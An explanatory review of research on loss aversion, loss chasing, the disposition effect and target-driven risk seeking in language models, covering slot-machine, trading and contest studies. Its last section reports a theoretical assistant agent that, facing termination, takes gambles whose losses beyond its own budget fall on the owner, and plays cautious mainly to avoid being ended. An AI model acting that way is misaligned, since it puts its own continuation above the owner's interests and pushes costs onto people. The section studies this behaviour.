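*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence that some models weigh losses and gains about equally. It also used even chances of a gain or a loss, and estimated a λ of about 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3. But the bets in Marks and Vollberg's study were hypothetical and never exceeded £12, so its results don't establish that a model would weigh a loss of £100,000 the same way.

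A model's rating of how a loss would feel is a poor guide to its choices. Gemini 3 Flash's fitted ratings are about +38 for winning £1 and −24 for losing £5. A model that chose by adding these ratings would accept a bet with equal chances of winning £1 and losing £5, which loses £2 on average. But Gemini 3 Flash took at most 10% of the gambles with the lower expected value.

Marks and Vollberg caution that this mismatch does not prove that ratings and choices draw on separate values. A choice always involves a comparison, and the ratings also lost most of their tilt toward gains when the models could compare outcomes. A more direct test checks whether a model's own ratings predict its choices better than the amounts of money do, when the earlier ratings are in its context. GPT-5 nano's ratings predicted its choices much worse than the amounts did. Kimi K2.5's ratings predicted its choices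 better than a prospect-theory fit that used the same parameters for all 30 runs, but worse than one that gave each run its own parameters. The advantage over the first fit could therefore come from differences in risk attitude between runs.

### Stock prices and a model without chat training

Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, using a stock-trading story. A share had risen or fallen by between 0.2% and 12%, and the model rated how it would feel to discover that it owned the share. When each outcome was rated in a separate prompt, both models again rated gains more strongly than losses, in all 60 runs. The difference disappeared both when earlier ratings were visible and when all outcomes appeared together. In the latter case, the ratings were almost perfectly proportional to the price changes.

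The choices in this version were too consistent to give a useful estimate of λ in five of the six combinations of model and condition. If a model buys whenever the possible rise exceeds the possible fall and declines when they are equal, any λ slightly above 1 fits its choices. The only usable estimate was 1.007, for Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings.

The tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. It also rated gains more strongly than losses, at about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5, so chat training is probably not the only cause of this pattern. The result is preliminary because the base model received an older prompt that did not state the 50% chance, and its provider withdrew it before the main experiment.

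### Why earlier estimates disagree

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reported broadly human-like loss aversion in language models. The average λ was 1.48 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.33 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 6.32 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 3.47 in a human sample.

These estimates come from a list of seven pairs of bets, in which the riskier bet becomes more favourable with each row. Following instructions not to explain, the model replied with only the number of the last row in which it preferred the safer bet. The rows are so far apart that, with Claude's average curvature, a reply of 6 is compatible with any λ from about 4.8 to 13.5. The method records the midpoint, about 9.2, whereas a reply of 5 gives about 4.2. This one-row difference more than doubles the estimate of λ, so Claude's average of 6.32 is much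 less precise than it looks.

When Jia and colleagues added a description of a person to the prompt, with details such as age and education, Claude's average λ fell to between 2.2 and 2.6, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed near 1.5.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, found weaker loss aversion in language models than in people. Only two of the nine models they tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, answered consistently enough to analyse. The models compared a gamble with seven sure amounts, and the prompt stated the gamble's expected value, such as −$95 for a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100. A model could therefore give the risk-neutral answer without any calculation, but when facing losses, GPT-4 was still risk-averse and GPT-4 Turbo was risk-seeking.

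*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found no stable pattern across seven models. Wang and colleagues used bets from the same economic experiment as Jia and colleagues, but posed each of the 35 pairs separately, 256 times. λ was 0.01 for two small models, 0.57 for Mistral 7B, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three others, and 4.00 for GPT-5 Mini. Wang and colleagues treat the values of 0.01 as signs of irregular choices, and two of the seven models did not meet their standard for a reliable fit. λ also changed when they replaced numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", which they had matched to each model's interpretation.

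Their formula has no separate term for decisiveness, which amounts to fixing μ at 1. If a model is more or less decisive than that, fitting the formula to its choices distorts λ and the other parameters. The estimates can also depend on the unit of money, because the differences in value between the same bets are larger in cents than in dollars.

Wang and colleagues also wanted quick, intuitive answers like those of human participants, so they switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. Marks and Vollberg allowed responses of up to 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which is more than enough for arithmetic. This difference may help explain why GPT-5 Mini had a λ of 4.00 in Wang and colleagues' study, while the smaller GPT-5 nano had a λ of 1.03 in Marks and Vollberg's.

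Newer models are also part of the explanation, since several of those in the 2026 study nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. But the studies differed in their models, prompts and fitting methods, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A better test would give the same models the same mixed bets with and without reasoning, and estimate decisiveness separately in both cases.

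### Risk attitudes across different tasks

A model can be cautious without being loss-averse. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that are cautious in one kind of task are also cautious in others. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind and obstacles, judged how urgently patients needed care, and divided money among three investments. Each model completed 100 trials per task.

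In every trial, the participant rated the danger from 0 to 100 as well as making decisions. Sun and colleagues then estimated how much risk each participant took at each level of perceived danger. This separates a model that underestimates a danger from one that recognises it and takes the risk anyway. The resulting ranks, from 1 for the most cautious model to 6 for the most risk-taking, were:

| Model | Drone | Triage and portfolio (same rank in both) |
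|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 6 | 1 |

Five models kept the same order in all three tasks, while Grok 4 went from the most risk-taking with the drone to the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues left out Grok 4 when they reported perfect agreement, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the rankings were random, removing whichever model fit worst would leave the other five in perfect agreement less than once in 2,000 times.

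Grok 4 was also less consistent within tasks. At similar levels of perceived danger in the triage task, it made its most common decision 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' sensitivity to rising danger was less stable than their overall caution, and their ranking by sensitivity changed from task to task.

The drone task is the weakest of the three measures of caution. Its score counts moves up or down as cautious and moves toward the goal as risky. But the wind pushes the drone left or right, and moving up or down cannot correct that, so the score may partly reflect how a model steers around walls.

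A stable order is also little evidence of how far apart the models are, and all six fell within a fairly narrow part of the human range. The order could stay the same even if every model took more risk in one subject than in another, so the result is compatible with Payne's finding that the story around a decision changes the choice.

None of the three tasks measures λ, because none tests how large a known gain must be to balance a known loss. Both this study and Marks and Vollberg's tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Claude was the more cautious of the two in this study and had a slightly higher λ in Marks and Vollberg's, but with only two models in common, that agreement could easily be a coincidence.

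## What a loss does to the next decision

A model that gives possible losses and gains equal weight can still respond badly to a loss it has already made. Two such responses are well known in people. A gambler who chases losses raises the stake after losing to win the money back. An investor who shows the disposition effect sells shares that have risen and keeps those that have fallen. Loss chasing puts more money at risk, while the disposition effect only requires the investor to leave a losing position open.

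### How one reference point can produce both patterns

Both patterns can arise when people keep measuring gains and losses from where they started. Suppose an investor bought a share for $100, and its price is equally likely to rise or fall by $20 next. If the share now costs $80, selling it makes the $20 loss final, which has a value of about −31 with the 1992 parameters. If the investor keeps it, the price will either return to $100 or fall to $60, and this gamble has a value of about −29, so the investor keeps the share. If the share now costs $120, selling has a value of about 14 and keeping it about 13, so the investor sells. An investor who measured from the current price would see the same even bet of $20 in both cases and would sell to avoid it.

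In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto (2025) explains the disposition effect this way, but uses "loss aversion" to mean the switch from caution when facing gains to risk seeking when facing losses.

Loss chasing can arise in the same way. In the earlier example, an agent that had fallen from $1,000 to $700 accepted a coin flip for $300 because it still measured from $1,000. If a gambler in that position can choose the stake, betting $100 has a value of −338, $300 a value of −313, and $400 a value of −330. The most attractive stake is therefore about $300, just enough to return to $1,000. If that bet loses, the gambler would need to stake $600 to recover but has only $400 left.

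λ does not affect the investor's two choices, or the gambler's choice among stakes of up to $300, because none of them mixes a gain with a loss. The finding that many recent models have a λ close to 1 therefore doesn't rule out either pattern.

A gambler may also keep betting after several losses because they think a win is due, and an investor may hold an asset that has fallen in price because they expect it to recover. The gambler's belief is wrong if each bet is independent, but the investor's may be reasonable. Researchers testing for the disposition effect therefore have to account for what investors expect the price to do.

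### A slot machine with fixed or free stakes

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* In the version of the paper revised for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, each bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake and otherwise loses it, so every dollar staked returns 90 cents on average. A model starts with $100 and can bet or stop in each round. Stopping at once gives the highest expected balance.

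Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed stake of $10 and 1,600 in which it could choose any stake from $5 to $100. The games were spread over 32 versions of the prompt.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stake | Bankrupt, free stake | Average loss, fixed stake | Average loss, free stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $4.25 | $16.99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $4.90 | $51.77 |
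| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $5.34 | $27.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $9.96 | $59.63 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its own stakes, but models with similar bankruptcy rates can lose very different amounts. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went bankrupt about equally often, yet Claude lost nearly five times as much per game. Claude played about 28 rounds per game, compared with about five for GPT-4o-mini, and the machine keeps, on average, a tenth of what a player stakes.

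Part of the gap between fixed and free stakes is also mechanical, because a player who always bets $10 needs at least ten losing bets to lose $100, while a player with free stakes can lose it all in one. Of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 769 bankruptcies with free stakes, 320 came from a single large first bet, when there was no earlier loss to chase.

A fixed reference point cannot explain the first bet either. With the 1992 values, including probability weighting, a person with $100 would refuse to stake $10 on this machine, but after losing $10 they would stake $5 for a 30% chance of breaking even. The theory therefore predicts that a player would never start, but would have trouble stopping after a loss. The models, however, placed at least one bet in 82% to nearly 100% of games with free stakes. Something else must have prompted them to start, and the casino setting is an obvious candidate.

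### Measuring loss chasing

Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by the share of the balance that a model stakes. If r is the stake divided by the balance, the index for each losing round is

max(0, (r after the loss − r before the loss) / r before the loss)

and a game's score is the average over its losing rounds. Suppose that a model has $100 and loses a stake of $10, so r was 0.10. If it stakes $10 again, r is 10/90, or about 0.11, and the index rises by 11% even though the stake hasn't changed. A stake of $18 makes r 0.20, which raises the index by 100%. Any stake of $9 or less counts as zero.

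After one loss, r rose by an average of 58% with free stakes and 10% with fixed stakes. The 10% rise comes entirely from the shrinking balance, but it is too low a baseline for free stakes, because losing a larger stake shrinks the balance more. A model that loses $50 of its $100 and stakes $50 again doubles r without raising its stake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and interpret the index as exposure to risk after a loss rather than escalation alone.

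Counting every decrease as zero also makes ordinary variation in stakes look like chasing. A model with $100 that bet $5 or $15 at random in each round, regardless of the results, would average about 60% on the index after its first loss, slightly more than the models' 58%. Random choices would also produce increases after wins, and the models' r rose by 28% after a win. The index is therefore weak evidence of loss chasing unless the stakes themselves also rise.

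The models' written reasoning offers some support. Lee and colleagues searched it for expressions such as "recover" and "win back". In five of the six models, these were 5 to 18 percentage points more common after losses with free stakes than with fixed ones. But a keyword search doesn't distinguish between accepting an idea and rejecting it. In one quoted example, GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to bet more to recover faster, then warns that this could use up its funds.

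### Betting again after a loss

To remove the difference in maximum stakes, Lee and colleagues ran a further test with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one group of games, the model had to stake the maximum in every round. In the other, it could choose any amount up to the same maximum. With the most elaborate prompt, letting the model choose its stake raised the bankruptcy rate by 7 percentage points at a maximum of $10, 37 at $30, 22 at $50 and 45 at $70.

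At the $70 maximum, Gemini staked less per round when it could choose its bet than when it could not ($48 on average, against $65), but it went bankrupt in 62% of games instead of 20%. It also played twice as many rounds. When Lee and colleagues counted only the bankruptcies within the first $100 staked, the gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 14, so much of the increase in bankruptcies came from playing longer.

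The results also depended on the prompt. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt under either rule at any maximum, and Gemini's results did not consistently favor either rule.

A free stake differs from a fixed one in several ways. The model chooses the amount, can change it after each result, and has a wider range to choose from. Lee and colleagues separated these freedoms by giving Llama 3.1 8B one more at a time:

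| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

The bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when the model could revise its stake, and raising the maximum to $100 did not increase it further. In a separate comparison of fixed and revisable stakes, the rate rose from 6% to 82% for Llama and from 1% to 15% for Gemma 2 9B. However, Llama placed any bets in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games, and Gemma in only 21.

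Lee and colleagues conclude that free stakes cause bankruptcies because they let a model choose its stake after a loss, when loss chasing happens. The table supports only the narrower claim that Llama kept betting after losses. Its average stake was lowest under the rule with the most bankruptcies, so these results don't show that it raised its stakes to win the money back.

The rules also changed how much a player had to bet to continue. After losing $70, a player with a fixed stake has $30 left, and the software stakes all of it on the next bet, while a player who can change the stake can continue with $5. Llama may have kept playing because it could make small bets, and then lost its money over many rounds. A rule that let players lower the stake but never raise it would separate this persistence from loss chasing.

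### When a model sets its own target

The same six models also took part in an investment game. In each round they could leave with their balance or choose one of three losing gambles. In the version for the two open models, Llama and Gemma, the gambles were:

- a 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake
- a 25% chance of 3.6 times the stake
- a 10% chance of 9 times the stake

All three return 90 cents per dollar on average, so a preference among them reflects an attitude to risk.

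Some prompts told the model to set itself a target balance and base its decisions on it. The bankruptcy rate was about 36% with this instruction and 19% without it. The riskiest gamble's share of choices rose from 26–32% to 38–42%. Many replies from the two GPT models hit a length limit before stating a decision, so the shares for those models are unreliable, though the share also rose among complete replies. An instruction to maximise the reward had no such effect in this game.

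The models also raised their targets during play. They did so in 25% to 37% of games with the instruction and almost never without it, counting only explicitly stated goals. A target that moves up cannot serve as a stopping rule. In one game, GPT-4o-mini doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for at least $500.

However, raising the target did not always lead to more bankruptcies. With the instruction, Gemma raised its target in 35% of games, but its bankruptcy rate was 10.9%, compared with 10.6% without the instruction. Llama's bankruptcy rate rose only from 7% to 11%. The four closed models account for most of the average effect, with increases of 16 to 33 percentage points.

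Some of this extra risk may be a reasonable response to the instruction, since a long-shot gamble can be the best choice when all that matters is reaching the target. That reasoning does not justify setting a higher target once the model has reached the first.

Letting models choose their stakes had less effect here than in the slot machine. It mostly made games longer and did not sharply raise the bankruptcy rate, so the slot-machine result may not carry over to other kinds of gamble. The maximum stake mattered more. In games with fixed stakes, the bankruptcy rate rose from 6% at $10 to 47% at $70.

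### Prompts, clinical terms and stronger models

The slot-machine prompt places the model in a casino and offers it a bet. Some versions added up to five elements, which were instructions to set a target, to maximise its reward and to consider that a hidden pattern may exist, and details of the payout and the chance of winning. In four of the models, when they could choose how much to bet, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59% with all five. A model may reasonably infer from such a prompt that the user wants it to play, especially since the money is imaginary and stopping ends the game.

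Prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of additions. A stronger instruction stated that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once maximises expected value. Under free stakes with a $70 maximum, it cut bankruptcy from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to zero for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for Llama. Llama's 47% is hard to attribute to misunderstanding the user's wishes, because the instruction had effectively told it to stop at once. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the instruction.

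Imitation explains little of the behaviour. Lee and colleagues put a sample game in the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stake. The example with rising stakes clearly increased the bankruptcy rate only for Gemini when it could choose its own stakes, from 21% to 52%. An error in the sample balances also made raising the stake look slightly more profitable than it was.

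The clinical vocabulary suggests more than the experiments measured. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices and do not claim that a model experiences craving or withdrawal. The comparison is loose even as a description of behaviour, because each game started with a new $100 and no model could return to gambling after earlier games had harmed it.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Two are small open models, the others are mostly cheaper versions of their makers' systems, and all are well behind current ones. Lee and colleagues leave frontier models to future work. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested came close to choosing by expected value, which suggests that such a model would stop at once if it knew the odds. However, nobody seems to have repeated the slot-machine experiment with a reasoning model.

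In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4, when the alternative was a certain loss, so newer models are not always more cautious. Maximising expected value would mean gambling on 25% of those questions, so gambling more often is a mistake only above that rate. The questions were separate and the models were all conversational, so the results don't show how reasoning models would behave when making sequential decisions.

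### Whether trading agents hold on to losing shares

Researchers usually measure the disposition effect in people as the rate at which investors sell winning shares minus the rate at which they sell losing ones. If an investor sells 30% of the shares that are above their purchase price and 20% of those below it, the effect is 10 percentage points. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) reviews research on human investors, in which more sophisticated investors tend to show a smaller effect.

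In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) looked for the effect in simulated markets where every trader was a language model. They used fourteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Some markets had 20 copies of one model, and others had 12 copies each of two models. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and the market ran for 20 periods after three practice periods. Each period, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 units. At the end, the software bought back every share for 14 units.

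With these numbers, a share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.7 in interest each period, the same as the average dividend, and both the cash and the share are worth 14 at the end. The agents' prompt included this value, a description of them as rational and profit-maximising, and a request to forecast prices before trading.

Agents were 5.0 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the last price was above their average purchase price. The difference was 3.9 points after controlling for differences between rounds and between simulations. Ouyang and Sui then also controlled for each agent's price forecasts, since an agent that expects the price to fall has reason to sell. The first estimate fell to 1.6 points and the second to 3.3, so forecasts explain most of the effect in the simpler analysis but little of it in the fuller one.

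Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price has its own influence, as it does in people. But their measure has a flaw that controlling for forecasts does not remove. They set the purchase price of the original four shares at 14, which is also what a share is worth. If an agent has bought no other shares, any price above its purchase price is therefore also above what the share is worth, and selling is the right decision. An agent with no memory of what it paid could produce the same pattern by selling overpriced shares and keeping underpriced ones.

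Price forecasts only partly capture this. An agent may expect the price to stay at 18 for several periods and still sell, because it knows the share will eventually bring in 14. A better test would compare agents in the same market and period. They all face the same price, so overpricing could not explain any remaining link between purchase price and selling.

The main estimates also pool all fourteen models, which behaved very differently. In markets with only DeepSeek V3 agents, prices stayed almost exactly at 14, so the agents could have had almost no gains or losses to respond to. In markets of GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B agents, prices were typically about ten units away from 14. The estimated effect probably depends mostly on models like these two, and may be weak evidence about the models that priced shares accurately.

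Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro about invented portfolios. The "disposition ratio" was 0.06 when the prompt described the model as an analytical investor, and at most 0.21 when it described a biased one. They give the human ratio as 1.60 and describe the models' effect as close to zero.

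The comparison with people is hard to interpret. If the ratio is the rate of selling winners divided by the rate of selling losers, as in some research on human investors, 1 means no effect and 0.06 would be a strong preference for selling losers. If it is the difference between the two rates, 0.06 is indeed small, but 1.60 is impossible.

The two sets of results may be compatible even if the effect in Yee and Koh's study is close to zero. Yee and Koh posed separate questions, so the models had not bought the shares themselves and had no earlier trades in context. Ouyang and Sui's agents saw their own recent trades and carried written plans from one period to the next. A purchase price may affect a model's decisions more when the model has a record of making the purchase, but testing this would require giving models the same portfolios with and without that history.

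### Agents with assigned loss aversion

In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied whether trading agents keep a strategy after it does badly. Their 32 agents traded five American stocks at 2024 prices. Each agent followed either a technical strategy, based on recent prices and trading volumes, or a fundamental strategy, based on company accounts. It could switch strategies every ten trading days.

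The researchers gave half of the agents a loss-averse personality in the prompt. They scored each agent on how far its returns had fallen compared with the previous ten days, in the periods when it kept its style. With GPT-4o-mini, a randomly chosen loss-averse agent had an 84% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen agent from the other half, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance was between 76% and 79% for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

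The difference disappeared when Li and colleagues assigned no personalities and divided the agents at random. This is a check on their method, as they say, but it cannot show whether the models are loss-averse by default, because two random halves of the same population should score about the same however loss-averse that population is.

The study therefore shows that a prompt can make an agent more likely to keep a disappointing strategy. A user who asks an agent to be especially careful about losses may not expect this. The study is weaker evidence about actual losses, because a fall in returns from 5% to 2% counts toward the score even though the agent made money in both periods. Keeping a trading style also differs from keeping a losing share, since an agent can sell every losing share it owns without changing its style.

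### Live trading contests

Several contests have given language models real money to trade. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions. They traded contracts on six cryptocurrencies, which let them bet on rising or falling prices with leverage (borrowed money that multiplies gains and losses). ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

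| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The six models together lost about 30% of their money, but their ranking is weak evidence of skill. If each model had an even chance of making a profit, two or fewer would do so about a third of the time. Each model had only one account, and all six traded the same few currencies over the same 17 days. DeepSeek led at one point, so a different closing date could have changed the winner. Nof1's report on the season, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, warns that early successes may be due to luck.

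The contest is better evidence of trading style, because each model made many decisions. AI World reports that Grok and Gemini tended to bet on falling prices while Claude mostly bet on rising ones, and that Qwen took the largest positions. A model that consistently bets in one direction can make or lose a lot of money in a single fortnight, whether or not it trades well.

Alpha Arena later moved to American technology stocks, with eight models in four two-week contests. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, the models lost about a third of the money overall, and they traded too much. If each result were an independent coin flip, six or fewer profits would occur less than once in 3,000 tries. The results were not independent, since all eight models traded over the same two weeks in each contest, but they are still better evidence than the first season's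 results that the models traded badly under those conditions.

Researchers would need records of individual trades to tell whether a model chases losses or holds on to losing positions. Its profits and losses cannot show this, because an agent can also lose money through fees, poor forecasts or bad luck. With the trade records, researchers could compare the size of an agent's next position after a loss and after an equal gain, and check whether it closes winning positions sooner than losing ones. They would also need repeated runs from the same starting point, because a model's decisions can vary between runs. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) criticises existing trading benchmarks for largely neglecting this variation.

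*When Agents Trade* (2025) tested several trading systems in live markets with different underlying models. The design of the software around the model affected behaviour more than the choice of model did, and some systems traded aggressively while others traded conservatively. A habit seen in one contest may therefore come more from the system's instructions and memory than from the model.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) draws on much larger records. In 3,505 accounts, copies of Qwen3-235B traded real cryptocurrency with their users' money for 21 days. Most agents in a second group traded at live prices with simulated money. Neither group showed skill at predicting whether prices would rise or fall, and the second lost money and did worse than a benchmark of ordinary retail traders.

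Thousands of accounts should be enough to detect even a modest disposition effect, but not to identify its source. Users wrote strategy instructions for their agents, so an agent that kept a losing position might only have been following its user's advice to wait for a recovery.

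## Risk seeking when behind a target or close to termination

A trader who doubles a position after a loss may be measuring gains and losses from an outdated starting point, as in the loss-chasing examples above. But the trader may also have worked out that only a large win can now save their job, and taken a gamble that is bad on average for that reason. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

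The phrase "gambling for resurrection" became common in work on failing banks, especially the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s. Once an association owed more than it owned, its owners had almost nothing left to lose. If a risky loan paid off, they kept a solvent business, and if it failed, the government's deposit insurance covered most of the extra loss. In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the idea to leaders who are losing a war. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may fight on for a small chance of victory, because soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm if the war gets worse.

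### Two gambles that need no bias

Suppose an agent manages 40 units of someone else's money and must reach 100 in a single step. It can take a sure gain of 10, or stake everything on a 30% chance of ending with 120 and a 70% chance of ending with nothing. The sure gain would leave it at 50, short of the target, so an agent that cares only about reaching 100 gambles. The gamble leaves the owner with 36 on average, 14 less than the sure gain would.

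Loss aversion plays no part in this choice. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameter values predicts the opposite choice if the agent measures gains and losses from 100. The sure option then has a value of about −70 and the gamble about −86. Probability weighting nearly closes the gap but does not reverse the order. A target that someone has to reach differs from a reference point because falling just short of the target is as bad as losing everything.

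Whether the gamble is a mistake depends on why the target exists. If the owner must repay a debt of 100 tomorrow or lose their home, they may want the agent to gamble. If 100 is only a goal written in the prompt, the owner would probably rather have the 50.

The second example concerns the size of bets. An agent has 50, wants 100, and can make even-money bets that it wins 45% of the time. If it stakes all 50 at once, it succeeds with a probability of 0.45. If it bets 1 at a time until it reaches 100 or runs out, the probability is

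1 / (1 + (0.55/0.45)^50) ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Bets of 10 succeed about 27% of the time. Each bet loses a tenth of the stake on average, so an agent that makes hundreds of small bets gives the disadvantage more time to wear down its balance. The single large bet costs the owner 5 on average, while the small bets cost nearly the whole 50. Not betting at all would be cheaper still, but then the agent could never reach 100.

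This arithmetic can produce behaviour that looks exactly like loss chasing. Suppose the agent starts with 50, bets 10 and loses, leaving it with 40. If it keeps betting 10, it reaches 100 about 19% of the time. If it instead bets all 40, and from then on always bets everything it has or just enough to reach 100, whichever is less, it succeeds about 33% of the time. When the odds are favourable, small bets work better. An agent that starts with 50 and wins 55% of its bets almost always reaches 100 by betting 1 at a time, but only 55% of the time with a single bet of 50.

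### Telling strategy from bias

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by holding the agent's position fixed and varying only the target, the deadline or the threat. In the first example, an agent that holds 40 should take the sure 10 if it needs only 45, or if it needs 100 but has six steps and can take the sure 10 at each one. An agent that gambles only when the sure option can't reach the target is responding to its incentives.

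Bias is the risk seeking that remains when nothing in the situation rewards risk. If two agents each hold 40 and have no target, deadline or threat, but one started with 40 and the other has fallen from 100, the second has no reason to take more risk than the first, provided the odds are known. Most experiments on language models change several of these conditions at once. Even in the slot-machine and investment studies, where instructions to set a target increased bankruptcies, the models chose the target themselves.

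### When a threat of termination leads to caution

A threat of termination encourages risk-taking only under some conditions. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) worked out those conditions for an agent whose only goal is to maximise its average total reward. They used a survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with random payoffs. Each payoff changes the agent's budget, and the process ends if the budget reaches zero.

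An agent with a budget of 10 that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10 itself. If b is the budget and R the payoff, the value of the agent's position is

v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + E[v(b′)]

where E means the average over possible outcomes, b′ is the budget after the payoff, and v(0) = 0. The first term encourages risk, because it ignores any part of a loss that exceeds the budget. The second encourages caution, because an agent that reaches zero gives up everything it could have earned later.

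Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The user leaves when the total reaches zero. The assistant has three possible replies:

| Reply | Possible payoffs | True average | Average for the agent (budget 10, last round) |
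|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer has the best true average. But in the last round, an agent with a budget of 10 prefers the extremely detailed answer, because that answer fails less often and the agent can lose no more than 10 whichever it chooses.

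With many rounds left, the same agent becomes cautious. If 200 rounds remain, the rest of the conversation is worth up to 1,400 points, so a 5% risk of ending it is an expected loss of about 70 points. The agent would rather ask harmless questions until it has built up some patience. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the agent switches from risk to caution when between 100 and 200 rounds remain. The risk of termination is only 5% per answer, and a larger risk would make the agent cautious with far fewer rounds left.

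More generally, an agent with a large budget chooses the option with the best average outcome, because no single loss can end the process. An agent with a small budget tends to protect itself when many steps remain and to take risks when few do. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this risk-taking "risk seeking", though they note that their use of the term differs from the standard one. The agent takes these risks because it maximises an average that leaves out the losses it won't bear, not because it prefers risk itself.

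The owner may have to pay any losses beyond the agent's budget. Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000 would not help, because an agent with a budget of 10 still loses only 10. A bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral outcome would work in the last round, because asking for more detail would then have the highest average score. But this method requires a safe action whose outcomes don't overlap with those of the risky one, and many real tasks have no such action.

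The owner and the agent can also have different time horizons. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead acts as if the end were near, even if its owner expects to use it for years.

These results describe what an agent would do if it knew all the odds and calculated perfectly. They don't show whether language models do the same.

### A coin game with three or ten rounds

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on a small version of the problem. The player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the player runs out of money. The researchers described the player as rational and asked the models which coin to flip first.

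In a three-round game, the expected final balance is $6.88 when starting with gold and $6.50 when starting with silver, if a bankrupt player owes nothing more. In a ten-round game, starting with silver is better, with an expected final balance of $11 compared with $10 for gold.

Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two conversational models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both. When the prompt asked for a quick answer without thinking, the reasoning models also chose silver in the short game.

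The pattern fits the theory, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it as qualitative, and they print only one reply per model and condition. In its replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated bankruptcy as a balance of zero in the three-round game but subtracted the full $10 in the ten-round game. Had it subtracted the $10 in both games, it would have chosen silver in both, so it switched at least partly because it applied the bankruptcy rule differently.

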